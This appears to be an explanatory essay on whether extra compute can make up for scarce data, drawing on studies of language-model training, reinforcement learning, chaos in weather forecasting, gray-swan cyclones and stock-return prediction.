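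Two changes fixed this. The first was much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero to discourage memorising. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The second was ensembling, training several models independently and averaging their predictions. Each model picks up different useful patterns from the same text, so the average predicts better than any single model.

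| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Equivalent increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with the best settings | 3.75 | None |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.3 times |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.2 times |

Kim and colleagues estimated the last two rows by extrapolating curves, and for the bottom row they extrapolated twice. Most of the gain doesn't depend on the extrapolation. The best single model they trained was worth 2.1 times the data, and the best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was worth 3.75 times.

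Developers can use extra compute to average over many models and penalise complicated ones. This is an exception to the rule that compute can't reduce estimation error when the data are fixed. Ordinary training finds one model that fits the sample. Averaging and penalising complexity in effect add a better assumption about which patterns will hold up in new text.

Even infinite compute would only partly make up for limited data. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve for each method. All the curves fell at about the same rate towards a loss of about 1.9, their estimate for unlimited data. At 200 million tokens, the avoidable loss (the amount above 1.9) is about 1.85 with ordinary training and about 1.27 with infinite compute, so compute alone removes around a third of it. In scaling-law terms, more compute multiplies the effective size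 of the dataset by a constant but does not change the exponent.

A one-time fivefold saving in data is still useful. Under Hoffmann's rule, developers who quadruple their compute should roughly double their data. If compute grows fourfold a year, the saving covers a little over two years of growth in the data they need. The web's supply of text would grow by only about 3% a year over that period.

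A single model can keep most of an ensemble's advantage while taking less compute to run. Kim and colleagues trained one model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. They also trained an ensemble of eight models on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. It averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly better than one model trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion.

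### How far the savings go

Q Labs, an AI research company, runs a public challenge in which entrants can use unlimited compute but only 100 million tokens of training data. Its own entry is the method in *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which gets many models from a few long training runs. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, repeatedly jumps up and then falls, and the program saves a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. Each new copy also learns to match the previous copy's predictions, which contain more detail than the text alone because they show which wrong words were nearly right. The method then averages the copies' predictions, using a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight. The most heavily weighted copies are often ones that aren't especially good alone but make different mistakes from the rest.

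This method reached a loss of 3.003 with 1.8 billion parameters and 256 total passes over the data, compared with 3.048 for an ordinary ensemble of eight models with the same number of passes. With 960 passes, the loss fell to 2.987. Nanochat, a simple public training recipe, needs 12.9 times as much text to do as well.

That multiple is much higher than Kim's 5.2, but the two are measured against different baselines. Kim and colleagues compared their methods with ordinary training that they had already tuned for scarce data. Against the nanochat curve, the ordinary ensemble of eight already cut the data needed by a factor of 10, and the new method raised that factor by less than a third. Returns also diminished quickly. Going from 256 passes to 960 took nearly four times the compute and raised the factor from 12.0 to 12.9, a gain of 8% in effective data.

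Xu and colleagues got a smaller gain, equivalent to about 1.3 times the data, by randomly hiding some of the input words during training so that the model couldn't rely on memorised sequences. The largest improvements mostly came where the next word was common but the text before it was unusual, such as a rare name or a mixture of scripts. This suggests that extra compute can make a model better at handling unusual situations made of familiar parts.

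Patel estimates that a nine-year-old has heard about 100 million words. After 960 passes over that much text, the Q Labs system correctly answered 49% of the questions on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing gets 25%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because children can also see and handle things. But it suggests that the system still learns far less efficiently than a person, even with more compute than almost anyone would normally use on so little text.

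The experiments with ensembles and strong regularisation used small models and datasets of at most 4 billion tokens. Ensembles may help less on larger datasets, or better methods may increase the gains. Nobody has found a method that cuts the data needed by a factor in the thousands, which would be necessary to learn from as little data as people do.

### Better data or better models

Developers can also search for better text instead of accepting a fixed dataset. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measures how much this has helped. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of recipes and collections. Because the loss depends on the collection, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

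At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the better data of 2025 improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and the better model recipes improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two kinds of progress were mostly independent. A formula that added their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

These training runs were about 60,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. At that scale, a model with Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters would use about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 collection already had about 9 billion. So the twelvefold gain probably came from the quality of the text rather than its quantity. The 2019 collection consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, curators were training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Because curators test their filters on benchmarks, part of the gain may be specific to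 benchmark questions.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models matters less. Much of that work lets developers use more compute by keeping huge training runs from breaking down, and a small experiment can't detect this benefit. Filtering may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from both mediocre and good text. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

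The result supports the data claim for pretraining at small scale, but finding better data also takes compute, because curators train models on different selections of text and compare them. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel that AI systems could run many such experiments themselves. However, curation can only choose among existing records, and Patel and Han didn't test whether synthetic data can expand the supply.

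### Making new examples with a checker

Where a computer can tell right answers from wrong ones, compute can produce examples that nobody has written down. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of doing this:

1. The model makes many attempts at a problem.
2. A verifier, such as a software test or a proof checker, marks each attempt.
3. Training makes the successful attempts more likely.
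4. The improved model moves on to harder problems, and the cycle repeats.

The method depends on the model sometimes succeeding by itself. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including a solution, and 1,000 almost certainly will. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, the developer will probably give up before it does. Patel argues that this is why companies pay experts billions of dollars a year for worked examples in each field. The examples make success common enough for reinforcement learning to work.

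Board games are the ideal case, because their rules determine every result. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, started with the rules and no human games, and became stronger than any person by playing against itself. Its opponent was always as strong as it was, so it could win some games at every stage.

In mathematics, programs such as Lean provide an equally strict test by checking every step of a formal proof. AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, wrote Lean proofs that solved three of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The problems were new, so its training data didn't contain the answers, but Lean could still check its proofs. A model can practise on other theorems in the same way and learn from each proof that passes, without needing a mathematician to mark it.

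### Can computation create information?

Information theory seems to rule this out. By the data-processing inequality, which Majumdar used to prove the reliability ceiling, processing data can't add information about the thing the data describe. The rules of chess fit on a page, so the inequality makes it hard to explain where the knowledge in AlphaZero's large network came from.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to the classical theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would know perfect play in chess as soon as it knew the rules. Real learners have to work it out, so they define epiplexity as the structure that a learner with limited compute can extract from data. Formally, a description of the data consists of a model plus whatever the model fails to predict, and epiplexity is the size of the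 model in the shortest description that such a learner can use.

A rough way to measure epiplexity is to plot the loss during training and take the area between the curve and its final level.

| Data | What happens to the loss | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The same line of code repeated | Drops almost at once to near zero | Low |
| Randomly generated passwords | Starts high and stays there | Low |
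| Varied text or working programs | Falls for a long time as the learner finds patterns | High |

By this measure, computation can create information. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules turn squares on a grid on or off. An observer with enough compute could apply the rules exactly, but one with less would do better to learn about the objects that emerge, such as gliders, which are small shapes that travel across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rules, so the second observer learns something that isn't explicit in the program that produced the data.

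This also helps explain why models can learn from data that they or similar models generated. Kim and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of real text and text generated by another model of the same size, and the trained model ended up better than the one that generated the text. The generated text made patterns in the original text easier to learn, even though it contained no new facts.

Epiplexity measures the structure in data whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task, and Finzi and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee good performance on new tasks. A simulator with the wrong rules could produce data with high epiplexity, and a model trained on that data would learn a lot of structure that the real world doesn't have.

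The data-processing inequality still applies to facts about the world. Suppose an insurer knows the shape of a coastline and the height of every sea wall. More computing can reveal which streets would flood in storms that have never happened, which is valuable information no one had before. But if nobody recorded whether the contractor finished one of the walls, simulating a million storms won't tell the insurer. Compute can help a forecaster work out the consequences of what is already known, and for many problems we don't know how much is left to work out.

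### What reinforcement learning costs

Even with a perfect checker, producing data this way can take a lot of compute. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token, whereas a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and is then marked right or wrong receives at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

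Ord's estimate of the compute required comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on a mathematics competition as compute grows about 100-fold. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Increasing reinforcement learning 100-fold raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as far. Going from 20% to 80% by training alone would then take two successive 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 seemed to confirm this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% as compute grew 10,000-fold.

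Companies could afford such increases at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning. If it makes up 1% of training compute, using ten times as much raises the total by about 9%. Once it equals pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord calculates that a jump in ability like the one between successive GPT models would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, which would be impossible once it makes up most of training compute. Pretraining grew by the same factor over the whole period from GPT-1 to GPT-4, according to the paper.

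Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this is a lot to conclude from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers. Better methods can also change the slope. In one published comparison, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older one. If the slope doubles, the factor of 10,000 falls to 100. That comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't show what happens at the frontier, but it does show that Ord's figure can change with the method.

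Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of about five to ten each year, as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones and teach models to reason more briefly. Reinforcement learning could therefore still be worth funding despite poor returns, because a company pays for a discovery once and can then sell it cheaply.

Other studies have fitted curves to reinforcement learning directly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that different methods level off at different ceilings, so a developer whose model has stopped improving may need a new method more than additional chips. Well below the ceiling, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that such curves gave highly reliable predictions only up to twice the compute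 used to fit them. Even over that range, predictions for programming and planning were less steady than those for mathematics. Forecasts that extrapolate 10,000-fold therefore call for caution, whether they are pessimistic or optimistic.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models pretrained on more tokens gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and that models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher afterwards. Making data with a checker therefore seems to work best for developers who already have plenty of ordinary data.

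### Slow, noisy and rare feedback

No tool can check forecasts about wars, markets and disasters the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. A forecaster eventually finds out what happened, but the feedback arrives slowly, reflects a lot of luck and seldom includes the events that matter most.

Slow feedback limits how many times the cycle of attempt, check and training can repeat. A chess program can finish a game in seconds, but a drug company may wait five years for a trial result, and a faster computer doesn't make patients respond sooner. The company can run many trials at once, which produces more results per round but doesn't let later rounds start earlier.

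Noise makes it hard to tell which attempts to learn from. If one trading strategy wins 52% of the time and another wins 50%, it takes about 5,000 trials of each to distinguish them with reasonable confidence. A website testing two advertisements can get that many visitors in an hour, so noise alone isn't always a serious obstacle, but an investor who makes one decision a month would need more than 400 years to test each strategy.

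Training on successes can then reward luck. Suppose a thousand programs each guess at random whether the stock market will rise or fall on ten days. About one of them will get all ten right, and training the next model on its record will teach that model nothing about predicting other days. More compute makes this worse if it only produces more guesses about the same ten days, because more programs will get all ten right by chance.

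An unreliable checker causes similar trouble even when feedback is immediate, and harder problems require a more accurate checker. Suppose a model answers hard problems correctly once in a thousand attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, the checker will accept 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so about 91% of the examples selected for training will be wrong.

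Rare events can make feedback misleading. Suppose a strategy earns $1 on most days but loses $2,000 on one day in a thousand. It loses about $1 a day on average, but has a 78% chance of avoiding the large loss over a year of 250 trading days and ending with a profit. A system that learns from annual results will usually conclude that the strategy works. If a thousand copies of the system trade in the same market in the same year, they will mostly have the same good luck, so their combined experience is worth little more than one year of data.

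Simulation can supply examples of disasters missing from the data when people understand what causes them, which is why developers of self-driving cars use it. For a financial panic, the checker would grade the model's answers against somebody's theory of panics, and the model could become very good at exploiting the theory's mistakes.

Past events also provide quick feedback, because a developer can hide the outcome of an old war, ask the model for a forecast and score it immediately. But a thousand practice rounds on the 119 wars in Newman's dataset still provide only 119 outcomes. If the results from text carry over, ensembles and strong regularisation might extract as much from those records as ordinary training would from several hundred. That could noticeably improve forecasts of common kinds of war, but would help little with kinds that aren't among the 119.

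## Tests on past weather: chaos and unseen storms

Weather forecasters have much more to learn from than war forecasters do. They find out within days whether a forecast was right, and they have detailed global records going back more than 40 years. AI models trained on these records now beat physics-based forecasts on many measures of average accuracy. But chaos limits how far ahead any method can forecast, and the strongest storms are so rare that a model's training records may contain nothing like the storm it has to forecast.

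### A game of pinball

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. AI Impacts, a research group, demonstrates this with an idealised pinball machine in which a ball bounces between three disks without friction. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart:

1. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, where the directions of the surface differ by an angle of at least d/R.
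2. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2dL/R apart, which is 5d.

An error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the next disk in the centre could miss it.

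A faster computer wouldn't improve the forecast, because the ball's path is simple geometry and the missing information is its exact starting position. Predicting each further bounce requires five times the precision. Improving the precision a millionfold, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, would add only eight or nine bounces. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos therefore limits what any intelligence can predict. In pinball, quantum mechanics prevents predictions from extending much further, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

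Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but past records give a good estimate of the probability. People can also steer a chaotic system instead of predicting it. Expert pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps where it behaves predictably. Some commenters on *superintelligence is not omniscience*, the essay's copy on LessWrong, added that chaotic systems respond strongly to small pushes, so an agent that keeps measuring and correcting could control one far beyond the point where prediction fails. Others pointed out that this control would end soon after the corrections stopped.

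### Is two weeks the limit?

Meteorologists have long put the limit for weather forecasts at about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace this figure to Jule Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. If the doubling time were fixed, each halving of the initial error would add five days to the forecast, and better instruments could extend forecasts indefinitely.

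Edward Lorenz described a stricter limit in 1969, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to them. Each halving of the initial error therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added five days, the second two and a half, and so on, infinitely many halvings would add only ten days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his model left out processes that affect how long forecasts can last. In simulations that include them and start from almost perfect conditions, the limit is about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

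Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI model that predicts the weather six hours ahead and forecasts further ahead by feeding its output back in. Like most such models, it learned from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Vonich and Hakim ran forecasts for 2020, which was outside the training data, and compared them with the weather that followed. They calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated the process many times.

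Across 732 starting times, the error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% each time. In a set of 61 forecasts fitted to 32 days of later weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and detectable skill lasted 33. The changes to the starting conditions were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

No forecaster could have made these changes at the time, because finding them required knowing what happened next. Adding the average change to every starting condition, instead of tailoring changes to each outcome, reduced the error by only 1–2%. The tailored changes cut the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast, but by only 21% in another AI model, Pangu-Weather. This is partly because Pangu-Weather can use only some of the adjusted data, but Vonich and Hakim conclude that the changes corrected errors in both the reanalysis and GraphCast itself. An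 optimiser given the outcome can use small changes to steer a flawed chaotic model towards it.

### The missing butterfly

In physics-based weather models, the smallest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that the AI model Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce this rapid growth. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found the same in AI models they trained themselves. In the AI models, small errors grow at the same rate as larger ones.

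Vonich and Hakim found that GraphCast lacks this rapid growth too. Their experiment therefore used a model without the mechanism behind Lorenz's limit, which makes the result weaker evidence about the atmosphere. They reply that their forecasts matched real weather for weeks, not just another run of the same model. They think the simplest explanation is that errors in small features have little effect on large weather systems. But their method uses hindsight, which leaves the other explanation open.

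Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They trained 12 networks of the same design on a simplified atmosphere with slow, large-scale variables and fast, small-scale ones. Networks trained only on the large-scale variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well and had no butterfly effect. Those trained on every variable at short intervals showed something like the butterfly effect, and their forecasts were about seven times worse.

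The published versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. Tiny errors grew rapidly in the version that predicts one hour at a time but not in the version that predicts 24 hours at a time, and the range of useful forecasts was 2.0 days instead of 9.3. This comparison is less clean, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover a day, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up.

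On this account, AI models forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small processes without simulating each one and its errors. Their lack of a butterfly effect may therefore help them forecast, but it makes them poor tools for finding out how predictable the atmosphere is. A forecast that beat the two-week limit without hindsight would be much better evidence on that question.

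AI weather models have already overcome a different limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting from data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. It assumed that forecasters would search those records for a day almost identical to today, which is close to how Hutter's lookup table works. Neural networks instead learn how one weather state turns into the next, and they can make useful forecasts from about 40 years of records.

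### Training without the strongest storms

Even if a storm is predictable several days ahead despite chaos, it may be stronger than any in the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could forecast such storms by learning from weaker ones. Tropical cyclones include hurricanes and typhoons, and the strongest are Category 5. The researchers trained the AI model FourCastNet on different versions of the weather record from 1979 to 2015.

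| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Full record | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, with all strong cyclones kept | About the same as with the full record |
| All cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 removed | Much too weak |
| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean basin only | Better than with none, usually worse than with the full record |

The researchers trained five copies of FourCastNet on each dataset and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They ran each copy from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm, so the five copies trained on each dataset produced 5,100 forecasts. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms, and counted a storm as Category 5 if that pressure fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa). They removed every sample with a tropical pressure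 below 988 hPa, about a quarter of the record.

Trained without the strong cyclones, the model forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hPa. If a forecast started with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. With such forecasts, people might prepare for a moderate storm and then face a devastating one. The usual checks wouldn't have revealed the problem, since this version was as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones.

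The random deletion shows that the smaller dataset didn't cause the failure. A lack of low-pressure examples didn't cause it either, because the remaining data included winter storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures. Those storms didn't help the model forecast tropical ones, which get their energy from the heat that condensing water vapour releases. The winter storms get theirs from contrasts between warm and cold air.

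Training on strong cyclones from other oceans did help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data only for the western Pacific, the model could still forecast that some Pacific storms would reach Category 5, and for 3 of the 13 storms its forecasts were about as good as with the full record. So the model could apply what it had learned about strong storms to a new region, but it couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

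A storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 shows how useful learning from other places can be. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, almost twice the maximum in the training data for that area. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted more than 50 mm. Storms of the same type had brought as much rain to other places, and the researchers suspected that GraphCast had learned from them. When they trained it further on data in which similar storms elsewhere never brought more than 30 mm, its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm.

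This shows that rainfall elsewhere strongly affects the forecast for Dubai, but it is weaker evidence about extrapolation than the cyclone experiment. Capping the rainfall hides strong storms but also trains the model on false totals, and a model that had never seen those storms might have done better.

GraphCast also underpredicts storms at the extreme end of its training data. It predicted 30 to 60 mm for the five heaviest rainfalls of this type from 2020 to 2023, which all exceeded 90 mm, even though its training data included one of 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the error to the rarity of such events and part to smoothing, which spreads rain over too wide an area. They classify smoothing as an optimisation error, so better training could reduce it without data from more storms.

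### Record heat and how to score it

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether AI models fail on other unprecedented weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with the leading European physics-based model. The AI models usually did better on average, but the physics-based model made smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts were capped.

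Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, reply that the comparison was unfair. These AI models learn to minimise squared error, so each forecast is an average of the possible outcomes. If the old record is 40°C and a model's information implies equal chances of 36°C and 42°C, it will forecast 39°C and seem to have missed the danger. A physics-based model simulates one possible future, which may well be the hot one.

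Wessel and colleagues therefore tested two AI models that produce many possible forecasts against the European centre's 50 physics-based runs, using heat records from 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, the AI models' probabilities for record heat scored 24% and 21% better than those from the physics-based runs. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 physics-based runs, while 9% to 21% were hotter than all of the AI models' forecasts. A simple statistical correction to the physics-based runs reduced that share to 9–16%, but their probability scores were still worse than the AI models'.

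The ranking depends partly on which measurements are treated as the truth. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain about 620,000 and 800,000 local heat records, but only 317,000 records appear in both. The AI models' advantage was inconsistent when one of these reconstructions was the reference, but their three-day forecasts scored 10% and 7% better against weather station readings.

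This largely answers the claim that AI forecasts of record heat are worse, but it doesn't show that the models can extrapolate, as Wessel and colleagues acknowledge. A record in their study had to beat about 1,200 earlier values for the same place, month and hour. Equally hot weather could have occurred nearby or in another month, and a model could learn from those cases, whereas there were no such substitutes for the deleted cyclones.

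### More storms and more simulated futures

The newer models have improved faster at forecasting the location of tropical cyclones than their strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI model forecast the storm's position better than the European physics-based runs for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still underestimated peak winds. The reanalysis that such models learn from also underestimates peak winds, so a model could reproduce it accurately and still predict storms that are too weak.

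One remedy is to add better data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a system that also learned from a worldwide database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. It used much coarser atmospheric data than regional models do, so such data evidently contain more information about a storm's strength than forecasters had realised.

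The system also uses compute to run up to 1,000 possible futures instead of the usual 50. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, 50 runs will miss it about 60% of the time, while 1,000 will almost certainly include it. But if the model makes every strong storm too weak, more runs will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probabilities.

Researchers could also create storms that haven't happened. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm instead followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Such storms could serve as training data if the simulation is realistic enough.

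### Would a larger or hybrid model do better?

The equations of physics apply even to storms that nobody has seen, so Zhang and colleagues recommend trying hybrids of these equations and neural networks. NeuralGCM, for example, uses equations for large-scale air flow and a network for smaller processes. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three purely learned models, using forecasts from a single day in June 2021. Only NeuralGCM reproduced the expected transfer of energy from small to large scales, but it didn't reproduce the rapid growth of small errors, possibly because its grid is coarse. Including some physics therefore doesn't guarantee that a model gets the rest right, and Sun and colleagues warn against assuming without tests that hybrids can forecast unseen storms.

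Weather models could be made much larger. The version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used has 37 million parameters, about 1,900 times fewer than Chinchilla. Real weather data is harder to increase because it accumulates only as time passes. Collecting ten times as much data as FourCastNet learned from would take more than 300 years. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that researchers have begun to measure how accuracy improves with more data but don't yet have a theory to explain it. The random deletion in the cyclone experiment suggests that more ordinary weather data would do little to improve forecasts of the strongest storms.

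Hiding part of the record from a model can show whether that model extrapolates, but not whether a larger or differently built model would do so. Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, though they expect their result to apply to other AI weather models because these learn in much the same way. They chose FourCastNet partly because it takes relatively little compute to train, but training their 25 copies still took about 700 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one processor running for a day).

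Researchers could test this further by deleting the same cyclones from the training data and training several sizes of one model, along with a hybrid. Compute would be making up for the missing storms if the forecasts for Category 5 storms moved steadily towards the true pressures as the model grew, but not if they stayed near 980 hPa at every size. Heatwaves and floods would need their own tests, because different processes drive them.

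## Tests on past data about markets, lives and online sharing

Unlike the weather, stock prices, school grades and what people share online don't follow known equations. To find out how predictable they are, researchers train models on part of the historical record and test them on the rest. These records vary greatly in size, from about a thousand months of US stock returns to the 852 million tweets used in one study.

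Most of these studies measure success by R², the share of the variance in outcomes that a model explains:

R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error ÷ mean squared error of always predicting the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average every time has an R² of 0. On new data, R² can be negative. If the best possible predictor would reach 0.4, the other 60% of the variance is irreducible. But if a model reaches 0.1, we know only that the best possible R² is at least 0.1. It could be 0.15 or 0.9. Researchers have tried to narrow this range in several ways, but each result can have more than one explanation.

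| What researchers do | Result that suggests irreducible error | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Try many different methods | All do about equally well | The data lack something important |
| Add more cases | Accuracy stops improving | The data contain too little about each case |
| Simulate a world in which they know every cause | Outcomes still differ from run to run | The simulation is unrealistic |

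### Very large models of stock returns

Stock returns are especially hard to predict because the signal is weak. The best models explain 1–2% of the variance in monthly returns. A variable that explains 1% has a correlation of 0.1 with returns, and it takes about 400 months, or 33 years, of data for that correlation to reach twice its standard error. The usual US dataset begins in the 1920s, so it covers about three such periods. Heavy tails and clustered crashes make this record less informative than its length suggests. Traders also erase patterns by exploiting them. If investors learned that shares always rise in April, they would buy in March, and the April rise would disappear.

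Even so, *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) reported that very large models predict returns better than small ones. The researchers started with 15 variables, such as the dividend–price ratio, inflation and the previous month's return, and put random combinations of them through sine and cosine functions to produce up to 12,000 features. A regression on these features then forecast the next month's return from as little as 12 months of data, with up to 1,000 parameters for each observation. An investment strategy based on the forecasts did better as the number of features grew. The discussion-paper version attributed much of the gain to the models' "remarkable ability to predict recessions".

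Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that when features greatly outnumber observations, the larger model's forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns in the training data. A month gets more weight the more its variables resemble the current ones. Most of the variables change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the latest ones, and the forecast extrapolates recent trends whether or not trends tend to continue. The model also takes smaller positions when the variables are volatile, which gets it out of the market ahead of recessions without predicting them. If Nagel is right, the model's results are not evidence that scale can find a signal in 12 noisy observations.

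To check this, Nagel altered the historical returns so that they tended to reverse. The model still followed trends and lost money. Nagel also scrambled the variables in a way that removed most of their information about returns but kept their slow movements and volatile periods. The model did nearly as well as it had with the real variables.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* that a model can improve as it grows without finding any signal. Suppose the features contain no information about returns, and the model has g times as many parameters as observations. In an idealised case, fitting the noise raises the error above its unavoidable level by a fraction 1/(g − 1). That doubles the error when g is 2, but adds only 0.1% when g is 1,000. The error falls as g grows because the forecast gets closer to the plain average.

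Guo and colleagues then compared the 12,000-feature model with simpler strategies. The table gives each strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return minus that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Invest according to the average return of the past 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 |
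| Invest according to the 12,000-feature model | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The large model's forecasts closely tracked the 12-month average and were slightly less accurate in both periods. When Guo and colleagues used the data to set the penalty on large coefficients, the penalty was at its maximum in nearly half of all months, which in effect switched the features off. Both strategies fell behind the market after 1975. Traders may have erased the earlier pattern, or it may have been luck.

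In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Malamud and Kelly (2025) replied that such challenges have "little bearing" on their theory or findings. But Nagel's experiment with reversed returns is hard to rebut, at least for models trained on 12 months of data. The experiment doesn't show that large models would find nothing in longer records. Nagel also accepts that a short history might be enough when a model learns from many individual stocks at once.

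### The limits-to-learning gap

A model can fail because there is no pattern to find or because its sample is too small. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) derives a way to separate these two explanations, at least partly.

Suppose someone forecasts next month's value by averaging the last four months. A quarter of the noise in each past value enters the forecast, so the variance of the forecast's noise is 4 × (1/4)², or 25%, of the variance in one month. If the values are pure noise around an average of zero, the forecaster's squared error should be 25% larger than if they had always predicted zero, which makes R² about −0.25. If R² is 0 instead, the forecasts must have contained enough real signal to offset the noise.

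The limits-to-learning gap, L, measures this added noise for any forecast that is a weighted sum of past outcomes. It is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the test period. Researchers can calculate it without looking at the outcomes, because the weights depend only on the predictors. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples:

true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

The true R² is the R² a forecaster would get if they knew the real relationship. In the example, L is 0.25 and the measured R² is 0, so at least 20% of the variance is predictable. If the measured R² had been −0.25, that lower bound would have been zero.

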